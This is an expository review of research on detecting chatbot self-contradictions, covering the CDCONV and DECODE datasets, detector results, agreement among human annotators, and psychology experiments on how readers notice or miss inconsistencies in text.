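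The programs imitated what users do when chatbots make mistakes. Some second messages were short and uninformative, such as "Emm". Others asked about a detail from earlier in the conversation or repeated the first question in different words. To rephrase a question, the program translated it into English and back. It could also substitute a synonym or an antonym, or add a negative. The table gives the share of final replies that contradicted the dialogue history or confused the two speakers' roles.

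| User's second message | EVA: history | EVA: roles | PLATO: history | PLATO: roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 4% | 14% | 3% | 27% |
| Question about what the chatbot said | 31% | 2% | 17% | 10% |
| Question about what the user said | 31% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Same, starting with "Do you know…?" | 62% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| First question, rephrased | 24% | 1% | 21% | 7% |
| First question with a synonym | 25% | 0% | 18% | 5% |
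| First question with an antonym | 32% | 1% | 16% | 3% |
| First question with a negative | 28% | 1% | 15% | 4% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary conversations with the same two chatbots, where the researchers found one contradiction in about 30 turns. They measure how easily a user can get the chatbots to contradict themselves, and are a poor guide to how often the chatbots do so unprompted.

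The most productive method, asking questions that start with "Do you know…?", accounts for a quarter of the 4,351 contradictions in CDCONV, but many of these may be lapses of memory rather than self-contradictions. In one example, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot agrees that they are beautiful and calls autumn its lucky season. When the user asks whether it knows which season they bloom in, the chatbot says that it doesn't. The dataset labels this a contradiction of the conversation history, but the chatbot has mainly forgotten what the user said.

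In the finished CDCONV dataset, 70% of the contradictions conflict with the conversation history, 18% are role confusion and 12% are conflicts within one reply. Each reply has only one label, even if several would fit. For example, one chatbot says it is in the third year of junior high and asks the user, "and you?" The user says only "Emm". The chatbot then answers its own question, saying it is older and in the third year of senior high. CDCONV labels this as role confusion, although the chatbot has also contradicted what it said about itself.

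Zheng and colleagues do not publish a chance-corrected agreement score, so it is hard to tell how reliable the labels are. Two annotators judged each conversation, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The researchers also checked 100 conversations from each batch and sent the batch back for correction until at least 95% passed. This check shows that the annotators learned to apply the researchers' criteria, but it doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

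### What context adds in CDCONV

Zheng and colleagues trained detectors on 60% of the conversations and tested them on 20%. They compared three kinds of input. One detector saw only the chatbot's two replies, and another saw the whole conversation. A third version used three classifiers in sequence, one for each type of contradiction, and gave each only the context it needed. The classifier for role confusion, for example, did not see the user's first message. These are the results for a Chinese version of RoBERTa:

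| Input | Accuracy, contradiction or not | F1, history | F1, roles | F1, within reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot replies | 75.7% | 63.4% | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Whole conversation | 78.6% | 70.9% | 43.3% | 28.8% |
| Three classifiers | 80.4% | 71.0% | 48.1% | 33.0% |

CDCONV is not balanced, so a detector that always answered "no contradiction" would score about 63%. Another language model, ERNIE, had the best score for role confusion, 49.5%.

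Seeing the user's messages helped most with contradictions of the conversation history, where F1 rose by more than seven points. Nie and colleagues had found the opposite on chatbot dialogues, where their pairwise detector beat the one that read the whole history. The training data probably explains the difference. Their detectors learned from contradictions written by humans, so any shortcuts they picked up from the wording didn't work on chatbot replies, whereas the CDCONV detectors were trained and tested on replies from the same two chatbots.

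In CDCONV, 60% of conversations end in a contradiction when the user's second message is a "Do you know…?" question, compared with 26% when it is a short reply such as "Emm". A detector that sees this message could use its form to guess whether the chatbot contradicted itself, which a detector that sees only the chatbot's replies could not do. Some of the apparent benefit of seeing the user's messages may therefore come from recognising how the researchers provoked the error.

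The low scores for conflicts within a reply are at least partly due to a shortage of examples. CDCONV contains only about 530, so the detectors had around 320 to learn from, and F1 tends to be low for rare categories. A detector also scores lower if it finds the contradiction but chooses the wrong type. In one conversation, the chatbot says that it likes dogs and later, when the user asks whether it dislikes animals, answers, "I don't. I like dogs!" The correct label is a conflict within the reply, but some versions of the detector labelled it a conflict with the history, and others missed it.

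### Restoring missing words

Jin and colleagues supplied context differently, using the rewriting model that completed the chatbot's reply about Johnny Cash. In another of their examples, a chatbot introduces itself as a huge fan of Star Wars. The user then says they have never seen a Star Wars movie, and the chatbot replies, "Neither have I." A detector that compares only the chatbot's utterances can't resolve what "neither" refers to. The model rewrites the reply as "I have never seen a Star Wars movie", and the detector then flags it.

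To train the rewriting model, the researchers took 10,000 conversations between people and had professional annotators complete any utterance that a reader could not understand without the rest of the conversation, which produced 40,000 training examples. The model is based on the language model T5. It takes the dialogue history and the latest utterance and produces the completed utterance.

In a sample of the chatbot dialogues, 58% of utterances were incomplete because they referred back to something or left words out. Human judges rated 98% of the model's rewrites correct and 93% complete. Some rewrites were wrong. For example, when one chatbot said that it had never been to the United States and "would love to though", the model changed this to say that the chatbot would love to travel internationally.

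Even so, the detector improved only a little. Rewriting raised the share of contradictions it caught in the balanced test from 70.6% to 72.9%, or about ten more out of 453. Jin and colleagues also report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over every possible cut-off, rose by 2.8 points on the balanced test and 3.2 points on the full set of partial dialogues, about a quarter of which end in a contradiction.

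The paper's abstract reports larger gains of 6.5 points in this measure and 4.5 points in the share of dialogues with both the verdict and the evidence right. Those figures come from different test sets, and from averaging three detectors that each used a different rewriting model. The comparison was with a single detector without rewriting, so some of the gain may come from averaging, which often helps by itself. The average caught slightly fewer contradictions than the best single version (71.7%), and its advantage came from raising fewer false alarms.

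Whether rewriting helps depends on how well it is done. A standard tool that only replaces pronouns raised F1 by only 0.3 points. A model trained to complete questions in question-and-answer sessions cut recall from 70.6% to 37.1%.

Complete sentences can still leave out information that readers get from the conversation. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes in one utterance that its brother lives out of town and in another that he lives in the city. Taken alone, these claims could describe two brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that there is only one.

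### How much each cause explains

A detector can fail because it was trained on the wrong kind of example, because it lacks the words needed to interpret a reply, or because it interprets both statements correctly but misses the conflict between them. The studies roughly estimate the size of each problem.

Training data has the largest measured effect, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. Zheng and colleagues tested detectors trained only on Chinese NLI data, and none scored above 66% on CDCONV, barely better than always answering "no contradiction". Training on CDCONV as well raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 65.6% to 75.7%, with the same two replies as input. That gain includes anything the detector learned about how EVA and PLATO typically write. On DECODE's chatbot dialogues, where the training and test replies came from different conversations and the selection problem did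 not arise, Sato and colleagues gained only four points by switching to chatbot errors, compared with eight by adding more human-written examples.

Missing words explain a smaller share of the failures. Jin and colleagues examined 95 contradictions that their detector had missed without rewriting, and found that the last utterance was incomplete in only 28. When they completed those 28 by hand, the detector caught 18. With automatic rewrites it caught 15, so even a perfect rewriting model would have helped only slightly more.

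Most of the other failures seem to require an inference. One chatbot in CDCONV says it works two or three hours a day, then gives its hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm. The detector has to subtract one time from the other to find the contradiction. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a chatbot says it has never been to the United States but lives "on the south side of the state". Missing knowledge can also cause false alarms. A CDCONV detector flagged a chatbot that said it was Hui and later that it came from Yulin, apparently because the detector did not connect the Hui, an ethnic group in China, with Yulin, a Chinese city.

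None of these studies gave the same test to new human readers, so they can explain why detectors fail but not how far the detectors lag behind people. The detectors they tested are also old. When Lewis and colleagues prompted GPT-5, a language model, to find contradictions in a sample of the replies that Sato and colleagues collected, it scored 89.4%.

The chatbots are several generations old as well. Most date from 2020 to 2022, and many of their errors, such as saying both that they had visited a country and that they had never been there, may now be rare. In this collection, annotators marked only 113 replies from an early version of ChatGPT as contradictory, about 3% of those with a clear label, compared with 31% to 58% for the other seven chatbots. ChatGPT's contradictions were not unusually hard to detect. The detector trained on the other seven chatbots scored 79.0% on ChatGPT's replies,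 its second-best result.

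## How far human annotators agree with one another

The annotators in the studies so far voted separately, so their votes give some idea of how well a single reader would do, although none of the studies tested new readers.

### Why people look perfect on unanimous items

Nie and colleagues limited DECODE's test set to items on which the verifiers were unanimous because they wanted contradictions with indisputable labels. This is sensible for testing detectors, but it guarantees that the verifiers score 100%.

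Suppose people write 1,000 contradictions. Half are so plain that every reader sees them, and a reader has a 60% chance of seeing each of the others. One reader would find 800 of the 1,000. All three verifiers would confirm the 500 plain ones and about 108 of the others (0.6³ = 21.6%), which leaves 608 for the test. The verifiers would score 100% on those 608, but a new reader would find only about 565 of them, or 93%.

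The same reader scored 93% on the filtered set and 80% on the full set, because the filter removed mostly hard items. Filtering also makes the test easier for detectors. When Nie and colleagues ran their pairwise detector on real chatbot conversations, it flagged 74.3% of the replies that three annotators had called contradictory, but only 46.3% of those with two votes and 44.3% of those with one.

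### The votes on DECODE

The researchers published the votes on all the written contradictions that they sent to verifiers, including the ones they discarded.

| Verifiers who saw a contradiction | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4,121 | 65.28% |
| Two | 1,211 | 19.18% |
| One | 497 | 7.87% |
| None | 484 | 7.67% |

The count in the top row is corrected to 4,121, the number of verified contradictions given in the paper's text, which fits the percentage beside it. Both versions of the paper misprint it as 6,214. That number may come from another table, since Nie and colleagues also give 6,214 as the number of training dialogues from one of their source collections.

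The average verifier confirmed about 80.7% of the dialogues:

(3 × 65.28% + 2 × 19.18% + 1 × 7.87%) / 3 = 80.7%

This only approximates human accuracy, because some writers probably failed to produce a contradiction, and a verifier who rejected their work was right. If the 484 dialogues that nobody confirmed all lacked a contradiction, the average verifier found 87.4% of the real contradictions. If the majority was always right, the figure is 92.4%, though that calculation measures the verifiers against their own votes. The table covers only dialogues that writers intended to be contradictory, so it doesn't show how often verifiers would wrongly flag consistent ones.

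Some dialogues were clearly more convincing to the verifiers than others. If every dialogue had had the same 80.7% chance of convincing each verifier, all three would have accepted about 53% of the dialogues and rejected only 0.7%. The actual figures were 65% and nearly 8%.

### The votes on chatbot replies

For the chatbot replies that Sato and colleagues collected, Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.405 when the earlier statement came one utterance before the question, 0.465 when it came three before, and 0.408 when it came five before. The votes on DECODE give a kappa of about 0.42, so by this measure annotators agreed about equally well on contradictions written by people and by chatbots.

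Sato and colleagues also found a contrasting result in cases where at least one annotator saw a contradiction. The other two annotators agreed in 78.4% of these cases for human-written contradictions and 30.4% for chatbot replies. The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to write ambiguously.

That contrast is too large. The 78.4% appears to come from the misprinted count in DECODE's table, because 6,214 / (6,214 + 1,211 + 497) is 78.4%. The corrected count gives 70.7%.

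The two collections also contain different proportions of contradictions. Every DECODE dialogue in the comparison came from someone trying to write a contradiction, whereas only about 30% of the chatbot replies had at least two votes. When most replies are consistent, many of the lone votes are false alarms. Suppose annotators catch 90% of contradictions and wrongly flag 10% of consistent replies. If every item is a contradiction, all three annotators flag 73% of the items that at least one of them flags. If only 30% of items are contradictions, that share falls to 45%, even though the contradictions are just as clear.

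A fairer comparison uses the share of items flagged by at least two annotators that the third flagged too. For the imaginary annotators, this share hardly depends on the mixture (75% against 71%). For the real annotators, it is 77% for DECODE and about 51% for the chatbot replies (inferred from the size of the collection). Chatbots' contradictions therefore do seem less clear, at least in this collection. Using a detector to select replies that were likely to be contradictory may have brought in extra borderline cases.

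Careful annotators can disagree, as the reply about the job interview shows. The chatbot wrote that it thought its interview that day went well "because they called me back to set up an interview".

The reply is a contradiction if "an interview" refers to the same interview. It may refer to a new one, since employers often call good candidates back for a second round and the chatbot says "an" rather than "the", but it doesn't say "another" or "second". The dataset labels the reply a contradiction, so at least two of the three annotators must have read it that way.

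An annotator who notices both readings still has to choose one label. Clearer instructions might help, but more care would not. If the instructions define a contradiction as two statements that are extremely unlikely to be true together, the reply passes, because a second interview is quite likely. If they define it as anything a typical user would take as a contradiction, the reply may fail. Sato and colleagues want chatbots to avoid such replies even if only some readers see a contradiction, because those readers will still think less of the conversation.

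Estimates of how often chatbots contradict themselves depend heavily on how many annotators must flag a reply before it counts as a contradiction. In a pilot study with ten annotators per reply, 36% of 1,750 replies to follow-up questions had at least one vote for contradiction, 17% had at least two and 5% had at least four.

### Judging BlenderBot's errors again

Nie and colleagues also took 76 points in conversations where people had marked a reply by the chatbot BlenderBot as contradictory. They had BlenderBot generate a new reply at each point and asked three verifiers to judge it. With standard beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, at least two verifiers saw a contradiction in 84.2% of the new replies, and all three did in 42.1%. The average verifier saw one in 75.0%.

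BlenderBot generated the replies again, so this is not a clean test of whether people repeat earlier verdicts. Many of the new replies may have been identical to the originals, which came from beam search, a method that involves no random choices. The paper does not report how many were identical. When a new reply was consistent, a verifier was right not to flag it, so people probably recognised more than 75% of the real contradictions.

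The average of 75.0% is close to the 80.7% for human-written contradictions, but unanimous votes were much rarer (42% against 65%). The mixture can't explain much of this, since both sets consist of items that somebody had written or marked as contradictory. A handful of unusually vague replies can't be responsible either, because the votes were distributed almost exactly as they would be if every reply had the same 75% chance of convincing each verifier.

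The detector flagged 69.7% of the same 76 replies, about five percentage points fewer than the average verifier. The paper also gives totals for a larger set that adds 100 replies from points where people had not marked a contradiction, which allows a rough estimate of false alarms. Subtracting the flags on the first 76 replies leaves 14 for the detector and about 10 for the average verifier. The verifier figure assumes that the published human total is an average over verifiers and includes the same votes on the first 76.

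When contradictory and consistent replies are weighted equally, the average verifier scores about 82% and the detector about 78%. This is the closest the original paper comes to a direct comparison. The gap is four or five points, rather than the 15 implied by assuming that people are perfect. With so few replies, the true difference could easily be zero or ten points. The answer key also came from earlier annotators of the same kind, which may favour the human readers.

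### Mistakes or real ambiguity

If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, careful readers could score close to 100%, and detectors may be far behind them. If they disagree because the replies are ambiguous, some items have no single right answer, and neither people nor detectors can score 100%.

For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the pairs based on photo captions and 32% of those from more varied text. Nie also led the work on DECODE.

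Some of the original disagreement turned out to be noise. Three of five annotators had said that if a woman is wearing headphones, she must be listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that she might or might not be. Annotators remained divided on other pairs. One caption describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and 50 of 100 annotators thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety".

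About 40% of the workers who applied to the study failed an entry test of five easy examples. Those who passed received feedback as they worked, and Nie, Zhou and Bansal blocked anyone whose accuracy fell too low. The remaining workers still averaged only about 92% accuracy on pairs where more than 95% of people had given the same answer.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the disputed pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

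By that standard, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one error. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only those that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some increase was inevitable because this procedure removes unpopular labels. But an average of 1.50 labels per pair remained after annotators reviewed their own work, and 1.28 remained after others reviewed it. Much of the variation was therefore not just carelessness.

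The two can be hard to tell apart. In one example, the text says a newspaper's price for an insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5, then rejected that label in the second round. Two of the other three annotators still thought the explanation for the label made sense.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model and found that difficult items, lasting differences between annotators and momentary lapses all contributed to disagreement. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked five annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Their average confidence was 5.39 on pairs where all five agreed and 4.67 where they split three to two. Annotators who disagree are thus often fairly confident, which suggests that they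 interpret the pairs differently, although people can also be confident and wrong.

Giving annotators more information doesn't necessarily make them agree more. When Riedler and colleagues replaced the captions with the photos they described, disagreement fell for 63 items but rose for 85. It is also hard to predict from an item's wording whether annotators will disagree about it. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) found that negation, quantifiers and similar features explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in disagreement between items. Filtering out sentences with words like "not" and "most" therefore wouldn't remove most ambiguous cases.

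These studies concern isolated sentences, mostly ones chosen because annotators had already disagreed, so their error rates may not apply to chatbot replies. But the 92% figure for easy pairs is a useful benchmark. If each of three verifiers has a 92% chance of recognising a clear contradiction, and their mistakes are independent, all three will recognise it 78% of the time. The figure for DECODE was 65%, and failed attempts by the writers could account for most of the difference. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the 42% for BlenderBot. Ambiguity is a likely reason, along with any new replies that were actually consistent.

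### What a fair human baseline would look like

A fair comparison needs readers who are new to the items, work under the same conditions as the detector, and have a rule for cases like the interview. They should judge both contradictory and consistent replies without knowing how many of each to expect, so that researchers can measure recall and false alarms. The researchers should also report how they screened the readers, since using all applicants instead of only the 60% who pass an easy test could change the result.

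The sample should include replies that people disagree about. Contradictions are rare in ordinary conversation, so a random sample would need to be very large. Researchers could include more suspicious replies, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results to match real use. With about 400 contradictions, they could measure a recall of 80% to within four percentage points either way.

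A separate panel, larger than the group of readers being tested, should supply the reference labels. When nearly all the panel members agree, the readers' and detectors' answers can be marked right or wrong. When the members still disagree after explaining and reviewing their labels, it makes more sense to test whether a detector can predict how they split. Asking annotators about one claim at a time, as Lewis and colleagues do, might also prevent some disagreements.

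Individual readers and groups need separate scores. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Nie, Zhou and Bansal recruited new annotators for their human baseline, but they compared the majority of 100 people with single models. The majority matched the answer key on 94% of the caption pairs and 86% of the other pairs, while the best model scored 79% and 64%. Those figures don't show how one person would have done. Comparing two annotators on conversations that nobody has filtered for agreement is closer to a fair test.

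## Experiments on how readers and listeners notice inconsistency

Nie and colleagues did not time any readers to support their claim that people detect contradictions quickly. Psychologists have timed readers for decades and have also counted how many contradictions readers miss, though in short stories and textbook passages rather than chatbot conversations.

These experiments put people in one of three situations. In some, researchers time people or record their brain activity without mentioning contradictions. In others, people read for a different purpose, such as rating how well they understand a text, and researchers check whether they noticed anything wrong. In the rest, people know there may be contradictions and have to find them, as annotators do. Results from one situation are a poor guide to the others, because a contradiction can slow readers down without their noticing it.

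### Slower reading after a contradiction

In 1993, Albrecht and O'Brien published an experiment whose design many researchers have since copied. In one of their stories, Mary is meeting her friend Joan at a restaurant. In one version Mary loves junk food, and in another she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. Joan arrives, the two chat for over half an hour, and a waiter comes to take their orders. In every version, the next sentence is "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries."

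Readers took longer over this sentence when the story had described Mary as a vegetarian. The sentence is not odd in itself and follows naturally from the waiter's arrival, so the slowdown must come from the description of Mary several sentences earlier.

Inconsistent sentences can slow readers by only about a tenth of a second. *Impact of Respectfulness on Semantic Integration During Discourse Processing* (2025) reports average reading times of 880 milliseconds for inconsistent sentences and 789 for consistent ones.

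Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, note that readers are typically slower both on the sentence containing a contradiction and on the one after it. In *Maintaining global coherence in reading*, which used a line-by-line task, readers reacted later to a contradiction when its sentence continued onto the next line.

Eye movements show a similar lag. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* reports that when a phrase referred back to something by the wrong name, readers' first pass over the phrase looked normal, and the difficulty appeared only when they looked back and reread. Most of them stayed on the same line, and few went back more than a line or two. That was not far enough to reach the original statement, so they dealt with the problem from memory.

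Readers can slow down even when a text is consistent. O'Brien and colleagues (1998) added a version of the restaurant story in which Mary remembers that Joan once joked to people at a party that Mary was a vegetarian. Mary never was one, so her ordering a cheeseburger is consistent. Readers were faster than when Mary really was a vegetarian, but still slower than in the junk-food version. If an automatic detector flagged the cheeseburger sentence in this version as a contradiction, that would count as a false alarm.

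Zwaan and Madden disputed this finding in 2004, arguing that the stories were flawed. Their own experiments suggested that readers go by the latest state of affairs. In a 2010 experiment by Kendeou and colleagues, the slowdown disappeared when the story included one more sentence, explaining that Mary lacked vitamins and her doctor had told her to start eating meat. This suggests that a chatbot's correction may disturb users less if it comes with a reason, although none of these studies tested that.

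### Brain responses to a single word

Electrodes on the scalp give a finer measure than reading times because they can record the brain's response to a single word. One such response, the N400, is a negative shift in voltage that usually peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. It is larger when the word fits its context poorly.

A word can clash with the rest of its sentence, or it can fit its sentence but clash with the story so far, as "cheeseburger" does when the story has described Mary as a vegetarian. In *Beyond the sentence given*, Hagoort and van Berkum report that the N400, a brain response, began and peaked at the same time in both cases, with the effect concentrated between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word began. If people worked out what a sentence meant by itself before comparing it with the story, the response to a clash with the story should have come later.

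Listeners also take account of who is speaking. In *The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message*, Van Berkum, van den Brink and colleagues (2008) played people sentences that did not suit the speaker's voice. For example, a man said, "If only I looked like Britney Spears", someone with an upper-class accent mentioned having a large tattoo, and a child spoke of drinking wine every evening before going to sleep. Brain responses differed from normal within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the start of a mismatched word.

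Some researchers had concluded that listeners notice a mismatch between speaker and message in a separate, slower step. In an experiment published in 2003, Lattner and Friederici found that the sentence "I like to play soccer" in a woman's voice produced a P600, a brain response that comes later than the N400. Van Berkum and colleagues found an N400 instead, and argue that listeners use the speaker's identity as they work out what the words mean.

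This is good evidence that people react quickly, but not that they identify contradictions. These sentences are surprising because they go against a stereotype, but upper-class people can have tattoos and women can like soccer, and the speakers have not contradicted anything they said earlier. The N400 is a response to words that fit their context badly, whether or not they create a contradiction.

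Researchers also average the recordings over many sentences and listeners, because the response to a single word is hard to separate from the brain's other activity. If people reacted strongly to half of the clashes and not at all to the others, the average would still show an effect at 300 milliseconds. We therefore can't infer from the timing what share of contradictions people catch.

### How a reader checks a sentence

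Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) explain that readers remember the words of a text and also build a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes. In a reader's model of the story about Mary, she is sitting in a restaurant with Joan, and she doesn't eat meat. Richter and Singer (2017) point out that some new information requires the reader to change what is already in the model, not just add to it.

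O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model is an account of how readers check each new sentence. Frick and Schüler describe three processes, which would go roughly like this for vegetarian Mary:

1. The word "cheeseburger" reactivates memories that share features with it, including Mary's diet. Nothing filters these memories for relevance, which would explain why even Joan's joke can slow readers down.
2. The reader links ideas that are active at the same time, so the cheeseburger becomes Mary's lunch.
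3. The reader checks the new link against the active memories. This is a quick comparison of features and not a logical analysis, so a poor match causes difficulty and a fairly good one may pass.

All three processes are automatic, and they overlap. They continue after the reader has started the next sentence, which explains the late slowdowns. Readers move on once the text makes enough sense to them, a point that O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold.

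Other psychologists agree that readers do some checking without trying to. Singer (2013), in *Validation in Reading Comprehension*, concludes that this checking starts immediately and doesn't depend on a deliberate strategy. Isberner and Richter call the automatic part epistemic monitoring. In a related model by Richter and Maier, if monitoring turns up a conflict, readers may then consciously try to resolve it. Whether they do depends partly on their goals and on how coherent they expect the text to be.

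According to Richter and Rapp, readers routinely detect inconsistencies in a text, as long as something has brought the relevant information back to mind. A pairwise detector compares the latest utterance with every earlier one by the same speaker, but a person reading a long conversation compares it only with those it brings back to mind.

The wording of a conversation can make an inconsistency easier to notice. When the person asks the stay-at-home mom how many kids she has, the question reminds readers of her earlier answer. The follow-up questions Sato and colleagues used probably have the same effect. Readers get much less help when a chatbot contradicts itself 20 utterances later, on a topic nobody has mentioned since.

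### Contradictions that readers miss or explain away

Checking can also fail when the wrong idea resembles the right one. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this mistake, now known as the Moses illusion, in 1981. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a connection to water, so people who compare their features only roughly may not notice the wrong name.

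Williams, Cook and O'Brien (2018) put the same error into short texts and timed the readers. In several experiments people did not slow down at the sentence about Moses, though in some conditions they slowed down at the next one. When the researchers encouraged careful reading by asking three comprehension questions after every text, people slowed down immediately. Readers can thus pass over an error without even the automatic disturbance, and how carefully they read affects whether it occurs.

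The Moses sentence conflicts with what people know, not with anything earlier in the text. Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018), in *Validation*, treat checking against knowledge and checking against the text as separate. Only a conflict with the text resembles self-contradiction, but people miss those conflicts too.

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, describe two preliminary studies in which people read a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in the psychology of vision. The readers rated how well they understood three marked passages, the last of which contradicted an implication of the earlier text. In the first study, 92% of 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second, the researchers told readers that some versions of the text were hard to understand, to make it easier to admit confusion,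 but 95% were still confident. When interviewed afterwards, none of them said they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet about it.

These two studies exaggerate the problem for chatbot conversations. The text never directly stated the idea that the last passage contradicted, so readers had to infer it. In the second study, only 63% of readers were confident that they had understood one of the two earlier passages, and only 47% were confident about the other. As Glenberg and colleagues acknowledge, someone who doesn't understand the beginning of a text is unlikely to notice that the end conflicts with it.

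Glenberg and colleagues suggest that people were so confident because readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar word. This saves effort and is usually reasonable. But if a contradiction doesn't cause any difficulty, the reader has no reason to stop.

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people brief paragraphs with contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradiction. When later asked what they remembered, these readers often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither. Others had reinterpreted the statements so that both could be true.

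Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results in a computer simulation of reading. The simulated readers who missed contradictions processed the text normally but put too much weight on their prior beliefs or on their overall interpretation. In a conversation, someone who has decided the chatbot is a childless woman planning her wedding might barely notice the word "mom".

Explaining away an apparent contradiction is sometimes reasonable. For example, a reader who assumes that a chatbot's call-back is for a second interview may well be right. Human readers are good at finding such interpretations, which helps them avoid false alarms but also makes them miss real contradictions.

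### Readers who know that they should look

Annotators know what to look for. Glenberg and colleagues gave 94 psychology students the same advantage in their main experiment. They told the students that texts could contain contradictions, worked through a practice text with two of them, and asked the students to write down the numbers of any conflicting sentences with a short explanation. The students could reread as much as they liked.

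The contradiction was always between the last two sentences of a text. For example, in a text about media and politics, one sentence says that polls show unexplained swings in voters' party loyalties and preferences. The next explains "this stability" in their opinions.

The researchers varied the context and the wording. Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while others read two introductory paragraphs first. In one version, the phrase "this stability" treats the stability as something the reader already knows about. Another version ends by saying that confusion keeps people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information. The table shows how many of the 47 students in each condition missed the contradiction, and how many of those still gave their understanding one of the top two ratings on a four-point scale.

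| Text | Contradiction presented as | Missed | Missed, with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

Glenberg and colleagues write that students missed up to 51% of the contradictions, but that figure leaves out students who missed a contradiction and were not confident. With them included, the highest rate is 62%.

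The introductory paragraphs made the task harder even though they did not separate the conflicting sentences. The researchers suggest that these paragraphs gave students more ideas to connect the last sentence to, so fewer students connected it to the sentence it contradicted. If the same happens in conversation, people will miss more contradictions as a chat gets longer, even when the chatbot contradicts something it has just said.

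The effect of wording is less certain. Glenberg and colleagues argue that readers look for a match when a sentence refers to something they should already know, but simply add new information to what they have read. Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, suggest an opposite risk, that readers may overlook a false idea when a sentence takes it for granted, as the Moses question does. In Glenberg's texts, the versions with new information were also more heavily reworded, which may have hidden some of the contradictions.

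In texts without a contradiction, 15% of the students who read one paragraph and 19% of those who read three also wrongly marked one of the last two sentences as contradictory.

People miss contradictions in simple stories as well as in texts about economics or medieval history. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) used the same stories in three experiments. In one, people simply read the stories, and they slowed down at the inconsistent sentences and at the sentences that followed. In another, people judged whether the sentences were consistent, and they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, and people did about as well on the inconsistent details as on the consistent ones.

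This last result suggests that readers had stored the information they needed but failed to use it. It also shows why reading times can't replace judgements, since about half of readers can still miss the inconsistency in sentences that reliably slow reading.

### A closer look at the misses

Frick and Schüler repeated the judgement task with larger groups. In the inconsistent version of one story, Henry and Arthur see some men in a park playing a card game. After an unrelated passage, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. In the consistent version, the men are playing a chess game, so the two versions differ by a single word. The stories appeared one sentence at a time, and people had to judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. The instructions included a story with an inconsistency marked and explained.

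Pictures, such as a drawing of the card game, did not help people notice the inconsistencies. Without pictures, people missed 44% of the inconsistent sentences in the first experiment, 38% in the second and 35% in the third. In the first experiment, they also wrongly flagged 5% of the matching consistent sentences.

Some people may have missed the inconsistency because they decided that the men played both games. Frick and Schüler checked this by asking at the end which game the men had played. After inconsistent stories without pictures, 66% chose the game mentioned first, 19% the one mentioned later and 12% both. Even if everyone who chose both had missed the inconsistency for this reason, they would account for only about a quarter of the misses. Most people remembered the first game, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation either.

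Obvious inattention explains little more. The researchers had already excluded people who did badly on questions about the stories. Seven of the remaining 180 people called every sentence consistent, but leaving them out would raise the detection rate by only about two percentage points. A subtler problem is that nearly all the sentences were consistent, including every one in the practice stories, which may have got people into the habit of pressing the same key.

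That habit is relevant to chatbots because contradictions are rare in conversation too. In the first experiment, about one sentence in 31 was inconsistent, close to the rate in Zheng and colleagues' ordinary chatbot conversations. The published averages give a rough estimate of how readers would score as detectors. A typical reader caught about 5.7 of the 10 inconsistencies and wrongly flagged five or six of the roughly 300 other sentences. Recall was therefore about 57% and precision about half, even though the false-alarm rate was below 2%.

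People therefore have the same trouble with rare contradictions as detectors do. Human precision can't be compared directly with the 24% that Nie and colleagues' detector achieved on full conversations, because the materials differ.

People in the second and third experiments also flagged statements that were unsupported but not contradictory. In some versions, the men were playing an unnamed "game" and Arthur later wanted to go back to the chess game. When there was no picture, people called the later sentence inconsistent 25% of the time in one experiment and 27% in the other. A dataset labeled by single annotators with brief instructions could easily include such cases as contradictions.

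### Why annotators do better

Even when people in the psychology experiments knew what to look for, they often did much worse than DECODE's verifiers, who confirmed about 81% of the human-written contradictions. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of this gap than differences between the people.

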